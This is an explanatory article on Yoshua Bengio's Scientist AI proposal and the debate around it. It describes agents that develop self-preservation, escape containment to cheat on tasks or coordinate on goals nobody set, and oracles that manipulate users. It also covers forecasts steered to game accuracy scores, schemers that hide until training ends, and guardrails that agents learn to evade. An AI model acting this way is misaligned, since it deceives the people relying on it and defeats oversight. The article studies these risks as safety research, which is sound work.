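# How researchers, AI companies and governments have received the Scientist AI proposal

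## What Scientist AI is and how the proposal developed

Scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, first sketched it in 2023. Since June 2025, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded, has been working to build it. Bengio presents it as an alternative to the autonomous systems that leading AI companies are developing and, in the nearer term, as a safety check on those systems. It is still a research project, and in late November 2026 LawZero's *Research* page listed its uses as ones the organisation expects in future. Its supporters and critics are therefore mostly judging a design and the arguments for it.

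### Agents, rewards and oracles

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. Agents range from chess programs, which act only within a game, to systems that plan a software project, write the code, run it and change course when a test fails. Developers usually build the latter kind in two stages. First they train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, the developers or another program score the results, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

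Bengio thinks both stages can give a system goals that nobody chose. The people who wrote the training text want to survive and sometimes deceive one another, so a model that imitates them well may do the same. In reinforcement learning, the score only approximates what the developers want, and a capable system may find ways to score well that they never intended. Some intermediate steps also help with almost any goal. One is staying switched on, because a system that is off cannot finish its task. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore expect self-preservation to emerge in capable agents even when their assigned goals seem harmless. In September 2026, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio cited recent incidents in which agents had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated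 toward goals that nobody had specified.

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The idea is older than Scientist AI. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed it at length in 2012, and Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that their design resembles it. They see the difference in how the system is trained. Earlier researchers often asked how to confine a superintelligence that already existed, whereas Bengio's group wants to train a system so that it is very unlikely to acquire preferences at all.

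### The early writings, 2023 and 2024

The proposal first appeared in May 2023, in Bengio's blog post *AI Scientists*. He modeled the system on a theoretical physicist who reads everything but never runs an experiment. It would propose theories and leave actions to people. The post also describes an early version of a second use, in which a system that understands the world well could estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause major harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a tiny limit set by humans.

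In February 2024 Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, turned this into a research programme. His starting point is that many theories can fit the same data. Ordinary training tends to settle on one of them, and if it is the wrong one the system will sometimes be confidently wrong. Bengio's alternative is to keep every plausible theory and give each a weight, following Bayes' rule:

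P(theory | data) is proportional to 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

The first factor gives more weight to simpler theories, where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one gets 1/1,024 as much weight. The second factor measures how well the theory accounts for the observations.

From this Bengio concluded that, to act safely, an AI should not take an action if any plausible theory predicts that it will cause major harm. The correct theory should be among the plausible ones, so when none of them predicts harm, the correct one does not either. But a neural network that only approximates these weights might never generate the correct theory, and Bengio called such missing theories the really serious danger for the approach. As a partial remedy, he proposed making sure that the system at least considers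 every theory that humans have already written down.

The mathematics followed in August 2024, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked readers to imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which one. A vote could go wrong, since the correct member may be in the minority. Listening to whichever member predicts the most harm is safer, because the true risk cannot be higher than that prediction. The paper proves a version of this that excludes implausible theories. A theory is kept if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be smaller than 5% of the weight that the correct theory had before any data came in. If that starting weight was one in a thousand, α has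 to be below 0.00005, which can let in many far-fetched theories.

In the paper's experiment, too much of this caution reduced the player's earnings. The researchers simulated a slot machine with ten arms that explodes, ending the game, if a payout goes above a set level. Only 1,024 theories of the payouts were possible, few enough for a computer to weigh each one exactly. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the player earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected hardly anything and explosions were frequent. At middling settings, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than averaging the theories' predictions.

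Bengio and colleagues ended by listing six open problems, including how to compute the weights at a realistic scale, how to avoid needless refusals, and how to stop an agent from learning the loopholes in its own guardrail. Bengio explained why he thought these problems were worth solving in a plain-language summary, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He argued that more computing power makes most catastrophic scenarios worse, but that with this approach it should bring the estimates closer to the correct ones and so tighten the safety bound.

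### The February 2025 design

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* combined these pieces into a full plan, written for a wide audience and without equations. Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories about what caused them, each expressed as statements linked by cause and effect. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

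Both parts represent uncertainty explicitly. The world model produces a weighted set of theories, and the inference machine averages over them. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and a new drug is certainly toxic according to one and certainly harmless according to the other, the inference machine should give a 50% probability that the drug is toxic. A conventionally trained network might confidently report either extreme, because its training objective does not discourage it from relying on a single explanation.

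Nobody can list all possible theories of the real world, so neural networks would have to approximate both steps. The authors expect the theories to be compact, but drawing conclusions from them to take a lot of computation. They give the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code although playing it well takes a large network. If the world is similar, the world model could generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine. There is limited evidence for this hope, and the authors concede that the relevant methods had so far worked only on small, specialised theories.

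Another difficulty is that most available training data consists of things people have said, which may be false or self-serving. LawZero addresses this with what it now calls contextualization. The developers rewrite the sentence "the Earth is flat" as a record that a certain person wrote it in a certain place on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is not. They reserve the plain factual form for a much smaller set of statements, such as proven theorems, program outputs and direct measurements. Whether the Earth is flat then becomes a hidden variable, which the system infers because it would help explain why people write what they do. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI* that a large number of flat-Earth posts would then teach the system about the people posting and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

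When users later ask a question in the factual form, they should get the probability that a claim is true, whereas an ordinary language model gives the sort of answer a person would. The 2025 paper already contains this distinction. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called the procedure a "truthification pipeline", and the name "contextualization" came into use in 2026. The procedure is still a specification. The mid-2026 paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists what contextualization must achieve and leaves the algorithm to later work.

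Why would such a system not be an agent? The 2025 paper breaks agency down into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent that person is.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. A classifier that simply learns the frequencies in its data does not.
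- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. Its only action would be to output a probability. A perfectly trained system would have exactly one correct probability for each consistent question, so it could not choose an answer for its effects. This argument is exact only for perfect training, which Bengio and colleagues say no real network will achieve. To keep goals from forming, the developers would train the system on a fixed dataset and never score it on what happened after someone used its answers, a property that LawZero later named consequence invariance. The system would also carry no memory from one question to the next.

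### Three uses and a guardrail decision

The paper describes three main uses for the system. First, it would help scientists by proposing hypotheses and choosing the experiments most likely to distinguish between them, which people would then carry out. Second, it would serve as a guardrail by vetting the actions of AI agents. Third, it would help people work out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. The paper argues against giving this third task to an untrusted agent, because it might plant flaws in its successor that no human reviewer would spot.

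LawZero expects the guardrail to be the first use of Scientist AI that it delivers. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers proposes to install an update overnight. The guardrail considers the plausible readings of the hospital's safety rules and estimates the chance that the update will cause harm. If the hospital has set a limit of 1%, the update goes ahead at an estimate of 0.4%. At an estimate of 3%, the guardrail blocks the update, and the agent must suggest something else or wait for a person to decide.

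The 3% might be the average of ten equally plausible theories, nine of which predict no harm and one of which predicts a 30% chance of it. If the hospital had set the limit at 5%, a guardrail that uses the average would have approved the update. Under the more cautious rule from the 2024 writings, the guardrail compares the limit with the 30% from the worst plausible theory, so it would refuse the update under either limit. The choice of rule and limit depends on how many false alarms people will tolerate.

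A risk limit that looks strict for one action can also be loose for many. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that if an agent takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 93%. By the same arithmetic, a 1% risk per action gives a total risk of about 22%, and today's agents may take far more than 25 actions.

The authors planned to build the guardrail in stages because they did not know how much time they had. An early version would adapt an existing language model. A later one, trained from scratch on the new objective, would not inherit any tendencies the existing model had picked up from human text and reinforcement learning.

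### LawZero and the turn towards agents

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to carry out this plan. According to its launch announcement (LawZero, 2025), the organization had more than 15 researchers and chose a nonprofit structure to insulate itself from market and government pressure. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, had incubated the project with philanthropic money and became its operating partner. In his launch post, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

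In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism about AI safety had risen "by a big margin" because of this research. In March an overview by Fornasiere and colleagues renamed the design's two parts the generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator, which judges how probable they are. In the new version the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, so long as the estimator that checks them stays neutral. This narrows the safety problem to the estimator, which LawZero also calls the predictor.

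In a May 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio said the next step after the guardrail was an agentic Scientist AI. It would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely each one was to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal. He conceded that his earlier presentations had stressed the non-agentic side so heavily that listeners could miss the programme's move towards agents.

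In April 2025, Bengio had already described non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), and he named the same aim in his launch post for LawZero. But someone who knew the proposal only from its headline, as a safer alternative to agents, could reasonably have seen the 2026 version as a reversal. In July 2026 LawZero followed with a formal safety argument for the predictor alone. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument rests on assumptions and leaves larger agentic systems to current research.

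### Objections that Bengio raised himself

Several of the best-known criticisms of Scientist AI appear in the proposal's own founding texts. In his 2023 post, Bengio used the name "AI Scientist" only for the part that generates theories. He called the part that answers questions the "AI Agent", because anyone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow its instructions.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers, and that in this sense it can be seen as an agent. If its training rewarded accuracy over the long run, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. Even without such a reward, a forecast can make itself true, as when a published prediction sways an election. If several forecasts would each come true if published, the system would in effect be choosing the outcome. The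 main remedy Bengio and colleagues propose is to ask hypothetically what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer, and to have a second copy of the system check whether releasing the real answer could cause harm.

The paper also acknowledges that Scientist AI could be misused. A user could ask for help in designing a biological weapon or a propaganda campaign. A user could also turn the system into an agent with a simple loop of ordinary software that asks it what an agent pursuing some goal would do next, carries out the answer, feeds in the result and asks again. The paper proposes guardrails against this too, but says that technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks and that laws and international treaties would also be needed.

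## The objection that a question-answering system can still act like an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI from alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, is that a system that only answers questions can still steer events, because people act on its answers and ordinary software can turn them into commands. Bengio and his co-authors raised versions of this problem themselves, but their critics doubt that the proposed remedies would still work once the system was more capable than the people using it. Much of the 2025 discussion reworked arguments that researchers had made about other designs before Scientist AI was proposed.

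### The tool AI debate

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a "friendly" AI agent. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes for distance and traffic and shows the user the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't trying to get the user to take a particular route, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

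Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only displays the calculation. He thought programmers could nearly always replace the "execute" step with a "display" step, and so get the intelligence without the danger. He also said a tool would have no goals of its own, unlike an oracle, which he understood from the literature of the time to be a confined AI that did have goals.

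Karnofsky anticipated some replies. If a tool needed more data, he argued, it could recommend collecting the data and leave the decision to people. Some team might build an agent anyway to get ahead of its rivals, but he thought a team that reckless would not stop to use the institute's safety theory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English and hard to turn into a program. A very capable planning system might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure a cancer, but no human could check how the protein would fold. If the designers then require plans that people can understand, they have to define understanding, perhaps as a match between the user's beliefs and the facts. The program will then be optimising the user's state of mind, because it will search for explanations that score well on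 that definition. The same is true if the designers score the user's satisfaction instead, except that the program will search for explanations that persuade.

Yudkowsky also doubted that software normally works as a tool. A car adjusts its fuel mix and a computer reallocates its memory without human input, which would come too slowly to be useful.

One part of Karnofsky's case has weakened since then. He assumed that programmers could find the "execute" step in the code and leave it out. Developers of neural networks do not write such steps; training produces a vast array of numbers, and nobody can reliably point to where the system compares actions, if it does so at all. Bengio therefore relies on the training method to keep the system from acting as an agent, and most of the later argument is about whether a training method can do that.

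Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an oracle's answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or change the world in ways that make it easier to predict. Steve supported research on oracles in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He was especially hopeful about oracles that do not improve themselves, though he agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody knew how to build one safely. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

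### Classifying chess moves and playing them

Matt MacDermott, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Bengio and 11 others, posted a summary of it to the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish. Raymond D gave the most detailed criticism in comments on LessWrong. MacDermott replied with his own case for the approach and said that the paper's arguments represented Bengio's views more than his.

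Raymond D thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and everything else. Bengio and colleagues contrast a goal-directed chess engine with a classifier. Raymond D replied that he could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality. If someone then plays whichever move it rates highest, the classifier has become a chess player, though nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, he argued that describing a language model as merely predicting the next word reveals little about what it will do.

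Researchers at Google DeepMind have built something very close to this classifier. They took 10 million games between humans, used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the moves, and trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict those evaluations. Each network estimates how good every legal move is, without searching through future moves. A program that follows the simple rule of playing the move with the highest estimate plays very strong chess.

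However, the chess program can have trouble finishing a game. *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* explains that the network sorts winning chances into 128 bins. With a king and rook against a lone king, many moves fall into the same top bin, so the program may switch between winning lines without ever giving checkmate. The researchers avoided some of the resulting draws by letting Stockfish finish the game when the win was nearly certain.

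As this example shows, Raymond D is right that using a classifier's outputs as moves is enough to produce strong play that looks purposeful. But the aimless endgames suggest that the network is not following a plan to win, at least not in the way Stockfish does. Much of the purpose in its play came from the labels, which Stockfish had produced by searching for good moves.

MacDermott accepted in general terms that developers could create an agent by training a model on the outputs of a strongly goal-directed system, but he did not consider such cases representative. That judgment is open to question because Scientist AI would learn largely from records of what people have said and done, and people pursue goals.

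### How training produces agency

MacDermott's main reply concerned training. In his view, four features make it more likely that training will produce a dangerous agent:

- The training signal depends on outcomes in the world.
- Those outcomes unfold over a long time.
- The system exchanges actions and observations with the world rapidly.
- A large part of the world lies between the system's outputs and the outcomes that count.

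At one extreme, MacDermott imagined a system trained on a company's stock price. It takes many actions every second for years, and the developers keep whatever raises the price. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent, because training had selected it for its ability to push the world into a particular state. Reinforcement learning on the language models of early 2025 was much milder. It also rewarded outcomes, but over shorter episodes with looser ties to the outside world. At the other extreme, MacDermott placed systems whose training score depends only on the output itself, for example on whether a probability matches the data. He saw no reason to think that agency was equally likely everywhere along this range.

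Raymond D agreed that there was a range and guessed that the paper's proposals all push away from agency, but he thought they would fail at superhuman levels of ability. In his first comment, he had written that the paper's distinctions between reinforcement learning and Scientist AI "all break down at high levels".

A commenter in the discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues objected that MacDermott's comparison holds computing power fixed. In practice, outside pressure may require a certain level of ability, such as being able to cure cancer, and agency probably helps to reach it. A less agentic method might then need more computing power to reach the same level, and the extra computing power could bring back some agency.

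To illustrate, the commenter imagined abandoning ordinary training and drawing a network's internal settings at random until one draw performed well. This procedure doesn't push the network towards any goal, yet the commenter doubted that anyone would call it safer. The developers would have to try an enormous number of draws to find such a network, and they could infer little from its good score about how it works inside. The commenter expected the net effect to depend on which ability the developers need, and suspected that only experiments could settle it. Nobody in the thread offered any measurements.

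### Agents built around an oracle

Even if training produced no agent, users could still build one. Ediz Ucar argued in an earlier exchange, recorded in *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, that simple scaffolding, or ordinary software wrapped around a model, could turn a perfect oracle into a highly agentic system. He was answering David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who had suggested that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar methods probably won't get agents for a long time. Krueger did not disagree, but replied that those developers would still go without agents for a long time, though someone else would get them sooner.

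In the 2025 thread, one commenter went further and argued that the system is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or act on any of its advice. MacDermott disagreed, arguing that a powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent them. If people change how they will respond, the agent has to change its outputs to get the same result. An oracle's answers depend instead on a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people plan to respond.

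Suppose an inspection system has found a crack in a bridge, and the engineers will close the bridge if the system reports it. An agent with the goal of keeping traffic moving has a reason to report that the steel is sound. If the engineers have decided to keep the bridge open regardless of the report, the same agent loses nothing by reporting the crack. An oracle that works as specified reports the crack in both cases. Its report can still affect whether the bridge closes, but the oracle does not choose the report for that effect.

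MacDermott's argument assumes that the developers have built the oracle to specification. He set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the truth of an answer does depend on what people do with it. He also conceded that a scaffold that keeps feeding results back to the oracle could in principle produce dangerous agency in the same way as long-horizon reinforcement learning. He was much less worried about an oracle that writes a plan for people to carry out.

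Raymond D was not reassured about plans. He thought it would be easy to build some kind of agent by accident, even without a feedback loop, as soon as an oracle's outputs consistently affected the world. Another commenter asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could exert optimisation pressure, a systematic push towards some outcome, if people asked it what code to put into a robot and then installed the answer.

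A question-answering system does seem to act like an agent when it is asked about plans. "Which program would make the robot fetch coffee fastest?" has a true answer, but finding it means comparing programs by their results, as in the first step of Karnofsky's tool. The user supplies the goal, and the oracle searches for ways to reach it. If the fastest program knocks over a child on the way to the kitchen, it is still the correct answer to the question. An honest oracle would also truthfully answer a question about who might get hurt, but someone has to think to ask it. This is one reason Bengio's group wants a guardrail to check actions separately, even when the plan comes from a system with no goals.

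### Several world models that fit the data

Raymond D also challenged the argument that a perfectly trained Scientist AI would have no room to choose its answers. In his view, the system could still choose how to fill in details that people do not know. Several world models might fit all the data, and each might give a different but consistent set of answers. A superintelligent system could choose among them, and its users might be unable to tell that it was doing so.

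In principle, the design already deals with this, because it averages over every theory that fits instead of picking one. The objection applies to the imperfect networks that people can train. One network might find only the theory that predicts a new drug is harmless, while another finds only the rival theory that predicts it is toxic. Each network's answers would be consistent, and no test against the existing records would distinguish the two. Yudkowsky had made the related argument about tool AI that a real planner never finds the single best answer, so its answer depends partly on what its algorithm can easily generate.

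The design's preference for simpler theories also leaves some freedom in what the ideal answer is. A theory's length in bits depends on the language the developers use to express it, so changing the language can shift weight from one theory to its rival. Enough data usually outweighs this effect, but the choice of language still matters for questions that the data cannot settle. Once the developers have fixed the language, the ideal answer is unique again.

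None of this shows that a system would use its freedom for a purpose. A network that overlooks a theory by accident will give wrong answers, which could be disastrous in a guardrail, but those errors need not all serve one goal. In Raymond D's scenario, something must make the system favour certain answers because of their consequences. MacDermott's reply about training addresses this point, since nothing in the proposed training rewards an answer for its consequences. The reply does not show that the networks will find the right theories, and Bengio had already identified missing theories as a serious danger in 2024.

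### Self-fulfilling predictions

When predictions are self-fulfilling, more than one forecast can be accurate. Imagine an election between A and B in which voters like to back a winner. If a trusted system announces that A has a 90% chance of winning, A's real chance becomes 90%. If it announces 10%, A's real chance becomes 10%. Both forecasts are accurate, and they tie on a common measure of error, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result. When a forecast p matches the true chance, this error averages p × (1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. Something other than accuracy must therefore determine which forecast the system gives, and that factor will largely determine who wins.

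The same formula shows why researchers worry about rewarding forecasters for accuracy. If an announcement of 50% would also come true, it would be just as honest as the other two, but its average penalty would be 0.25. A system trained to minimise its penalty across published forecasts would learn to favour forecasts that lead to lopsided elections, because their results are easier to predict.

One remedy is to put the announcement into the question. The users no longer ask "Will A win?" They ask what would follow if the system published a particular forecast:

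- If it publishes "A is the favourite, at 90%", A's chance is 90%.
- If it publishes "B is the favourite, with A at 10%", A's chance is 10%.
- If it publishes nothing, A's chance is, say, 55%.

Each question now has a single answer, and a system that reports all three has not favoured either candidate. But someone still has to decide which forecast to publish, if any. A rule of publishing only accurate forecasts does not settle the choice, because both announcements would be accurate. Publishing the 55% figure might not be safe either, because it describes an election in which voters see no forecast. Publishing all three answers would also be an announcement, with effects that none of them covers. The remedy therefore moves the choice from the system to its users, who can at least see that they are making it.

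Bengio and colleagues mostly rely on the third kind of question, about a world where the system does not exist or has no effect. Rubi and Johannes, who worked on oracles in the SERI MATS research programme, had earlier found several weaknesses in this approach. Developers could train a system to answer such questions by hiding a small share of its forecasts until the results are known, and training it only on those cases. But if a hidden forecast matters to users, they will probably rephrase the question and ask again, and the second answer will influence the result that the developers meant to protect.

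A second oracle also causes trouble. In one of their examples, OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices on the assumption that nobody will see its own answer. But each oracle takes into account that people will see the other's forecast, and predicts what will happen as a result. The only stable results are forecasts that come true once published, so the problem returns even though each oracle follows its instructions. Raymond D similarly wrote that the paper's hypothetical questions break down "in the face of collusion". The semiconductor example is arguably more troubling, because it does not require the oracles to collude.

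Rubi and Johannes also point out that asking about an imaginary world does not guarantee an answer chosen without regard to its real effects. Someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows the fight is fictional, but may still pick the answer that impresses friends. Rubi and Johannes want a "consequence-blind" oracle, meaning one that ignores the effects of its prediction. They considered this unlikely to arise by default and did not know how to train for it. LawZero has since tried to state a similar requirement as a formal condition on training, which a later section covers.

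### When the forecast guides a decision

Forecasts that people use to choose an action create a further problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For some patients, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a prediction of 20% leads to no extra care, so the risk stays at 90%. Because no prediction can match the true risk, a system that has learned to maximise its accuracy will predict exactly 70%, the closest it can get, and the patient will not receive extra care.

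Asking two conditional questions doesn't solve this, because the hospital can only check the prediction for the option it chooses. The honest answers are a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, so a doctor would give the extra care. But under the formula used for the election, the average penalty is 0.09 for a correct forecast of 90% and 0.16 for a correct forecast of 20%. A system that aims only to minimize its penalty therefore does better if the hospital withholds the care, and it can bring that about by claiming that extra care would push the risk above 90%. The hospital wouldn't discover that this claim was false, because it would never try the care.

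Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easily predicted outcome, since that helps every predictor equally. He proves that honest predictions are an equilibrium under this scheme and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action. The main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment.

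Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this problem because its developers would never score it on what happened after someone used its answers. Hudson lists several ways in which manipulative predictions could arise even without such scoring. A network might learn during training to search for predictions that score well. It might also learn from historical data, where its answers could not affect anything, and then behave differently once its answers can affect events. Competition can have a similar effect. If customers keep buying the forecaster whose published predictions come true most often, the market rewards self-fulfilling forecasts even though the developers never did, and training one model carefully does not remove that pressure.

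### What a predictor learns from agents

To predict people well, a system has to understand how they pursue goals, including how they deceive each other. Raymond D noted that some existing methods depend on this. A decision transformer, for example, is trained to predict actions from records of past behaviour and the rewards that followed. When a user prompts it to continue a record with a high reward, it produces the kind of actions that led to high rewards before, which turns its predictions into goal-directed behaviour.

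Raymond D also thought that this knowledge might "jump the gap", meaning that a model that has learned to predict deceptive agents could apply the pattern to its own situation. The paper says that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness and no persistent goals, because it only generates hypotheses and evaluates answers. Raymond D found this hard to believe, since a powerful enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself. He added that a system able to predict almost anything would know how to get around most of the safeguards that the paper describes.

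Another critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the system would be hard to train without human writing, and that training on such writing brings back the original problem of a model that may play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues expect their training objective to let the system model dangerous agents without becoming one, much as a detective can work out a murderer's plan without wanting to kill anyone. Contextualization, which records a lie as something a person said, is meant to help with this, but it addresses imitation more directly than the problem of a system that reasons about its own position.

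Alignment researchers had already argued over whether ordinary predictive training could produce a schemer. Sceptics pointed out that training works in small steps. A half-formed schemer would sometimes misjudge its situation and give a manipulative answer during training, where manipulation is not rewarded. Training would then weaken whatever had made its predictions worse. Others replied that a system might give only good predictions until it could recognise that training had ended, so training would never have an error to correct. The sceptics' account fits how training normally works, but it depends on the errors appearing early enough. The thread about Scientist AI did not settle the question, and nobody in it had a trained system to examine.

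### How far apart the two sides are

By the end of their exchange, Raymond D and MacDermott disagreed about less than their opening comments suggested. Raymond D said he could not tell how much the paper's sharp distinctions reflected a real disagreement and how much they came from trying to be concise and approachable. MacDermott accepted that scaffolding can turn an oracle into an agent, and that training might produce an agent by accident, because researchers do not understand training well enough to rule it out. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how likely such an accident is and how dangerous an oracle's plans would be.

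Raymond D called the direction promising but doubted that it provides any assurance of safety. A method that makes agency less likely is worth having, but Bengio wants a system that people can trust when it is far more capable than they are, and reducing the chance of agency may not be enough for that.

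## The objection that Scientist AI would be inaccurate or uncompetitive

Two critics who read the 2025 paper argued on LessWrong that even if Scientist AI never acted like an agent, it might not work well enough to matter. One wrote a short essay saying that a system cannot learn how the world works without acting in it, so Scientist AI would fall behind systems that act. The other posted about twenty point-by-point notes on the paper, several of which question whether the probabilities Scientist AI is meant to produce would be accurate, or would exist at all.

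### What passive records cannot show

The essay's theoretical argument comes from the study of causal inference. Two things can go together because one causes the other, because the causation runs the opposite way, because something else causes both, or because of how someone selected the data. Suppose a farming cooperative has records of 1,000 fields. Half of the fields have many earthworms (X), half give a good harvest (Y), and the two agree 80% of the time:

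| | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Many worms | 400 | 100 |
| Few worms | 100 | 400 |

The cooperative wants to know whether to buy worms. Three explanations fit the table exactly. If worms cause good harvests, putting them into every field will make 80% of harvests good. If instead good harvests attract worms by leaving more plant matter for them to eat, or rich soil favours both worms and crops, buying worms will change nothing and 50% of harvests will be good.

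More records of the same kind do not help. A Bayesian system that starts with equal weights on the first two explanations will still weight them equally after a million fields, because both explain every record equally well. It should answer 65%, the average of 80% and 50%, when asked what would happen if the cooperative bought worms. That answer reflects the system's uncertainty, but it does not tell the cooperative which explanation is right.

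The essayist saw a tension here that runs through the proposal. Bengio wants the system to find causes but trains it on conditional probabilities, which only describe how often things go together. Reinforcement learning lets a system act and see what follows, but Bengio considers it the most dangerous method. For data like the table, the objection is mathematically correct, and a larger network would not change that. But the essayist claimed only that the correct causal model is out of reach "without causal assumptions or taking actions". The replies supply assumptions or point to actions that other people have taken.

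### Time order, human knowledge and past experiments

A commenter on the essay pointed out that it is easy to add one very useful assumption, that causes generally precede effects. LawZero has since built this assumption into its mathematics. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which no later event causes an earlier one. If the cooperative counted its worms in spring, the following autumn's harvest cannot have attracted them. But the rich soil was there before both, so it could still have caused both. With equal weights on the two remaining explanations, the answer is still 65%. The essayist replied that time order would not help much, which is correct for hidden common causes.

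Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Bengio and colleagues note that their formalism leaves open whether an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds or the reverse. Nobody can change one without changing the other, so choosing the wrong direction would not lead to a bad decision.

The commenter also assumed that people are usually right when they describe causes. For example, agricultural textbooks explain what worms do to soil, and a system that reads them can give that explanation more weight. The essayist replied that such a system would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist, because it could only assemble causal ideas that people had already written down.

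The written record is more useful than this reply suggests, because it contains experiments as well as opinions. If a researcher added worms to 50 randomly chosen fields and published the harvests, a reader would learn as much about the worms' effect as the researcher did, without running the experiment. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could also learn from records of what happened when any other agent acted. Some forms of reinforcement learning, by contrast, require the system being trained to make new attempts itself.

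How useful such records are depends on why people acted as they did. If farmers buy worms only for their best fields, the records will make worms look more effective than they are. A system that chooses its own actions can avoid this problem by randomising them, but one that learns from other people's actions has to work out their reasons, which may not be recorded.

Experiments provide some evidence on how far passive training can go. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) describes agents that learned only by imitating expert data but could later use experiments to find causal links absent from that data. Language models trained only to predict the next word also picked up experimental strategies from a few explained examples in a prompt. So a system can learn how to experiment without experimenting during training. But the result holds only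 if the system can intervene afterwards, and for a non-agentic Scientist AI, people would have to carry out the interventions.

### Choosing new experiments

When existing records do not settle a question, Scientist AI is supposed to identify an experiment that would. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed ranking experiments by expected information gain, which is how much, on average, a result should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. To estimate this, the system would repeatedly pick a candidate experiment, draw a theory from its weighted set and simulate a result as if that theory were true. A second network would learn to propose experiments that score well, and a guardrail would screen out any that are dangerous or unethical.

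The worm example shows why this works. If worms either cause good harvests or do not, and both are equally likely, the cooperative has one bit of uncertainty. Another passive record is worth nothing. Adding worms to one randomly chosen field is worth

H(0.65) − ½ [H(0.8) + H(0.5)] ≈ 0.93 − 0.86 = 0.07 bits,

where H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability p. That isn't much, but it adds up. If the cooperative adds worms to 20 such fields and 16 give good harvests, the odds that worms are the cause rise from even to about 47 to 1.

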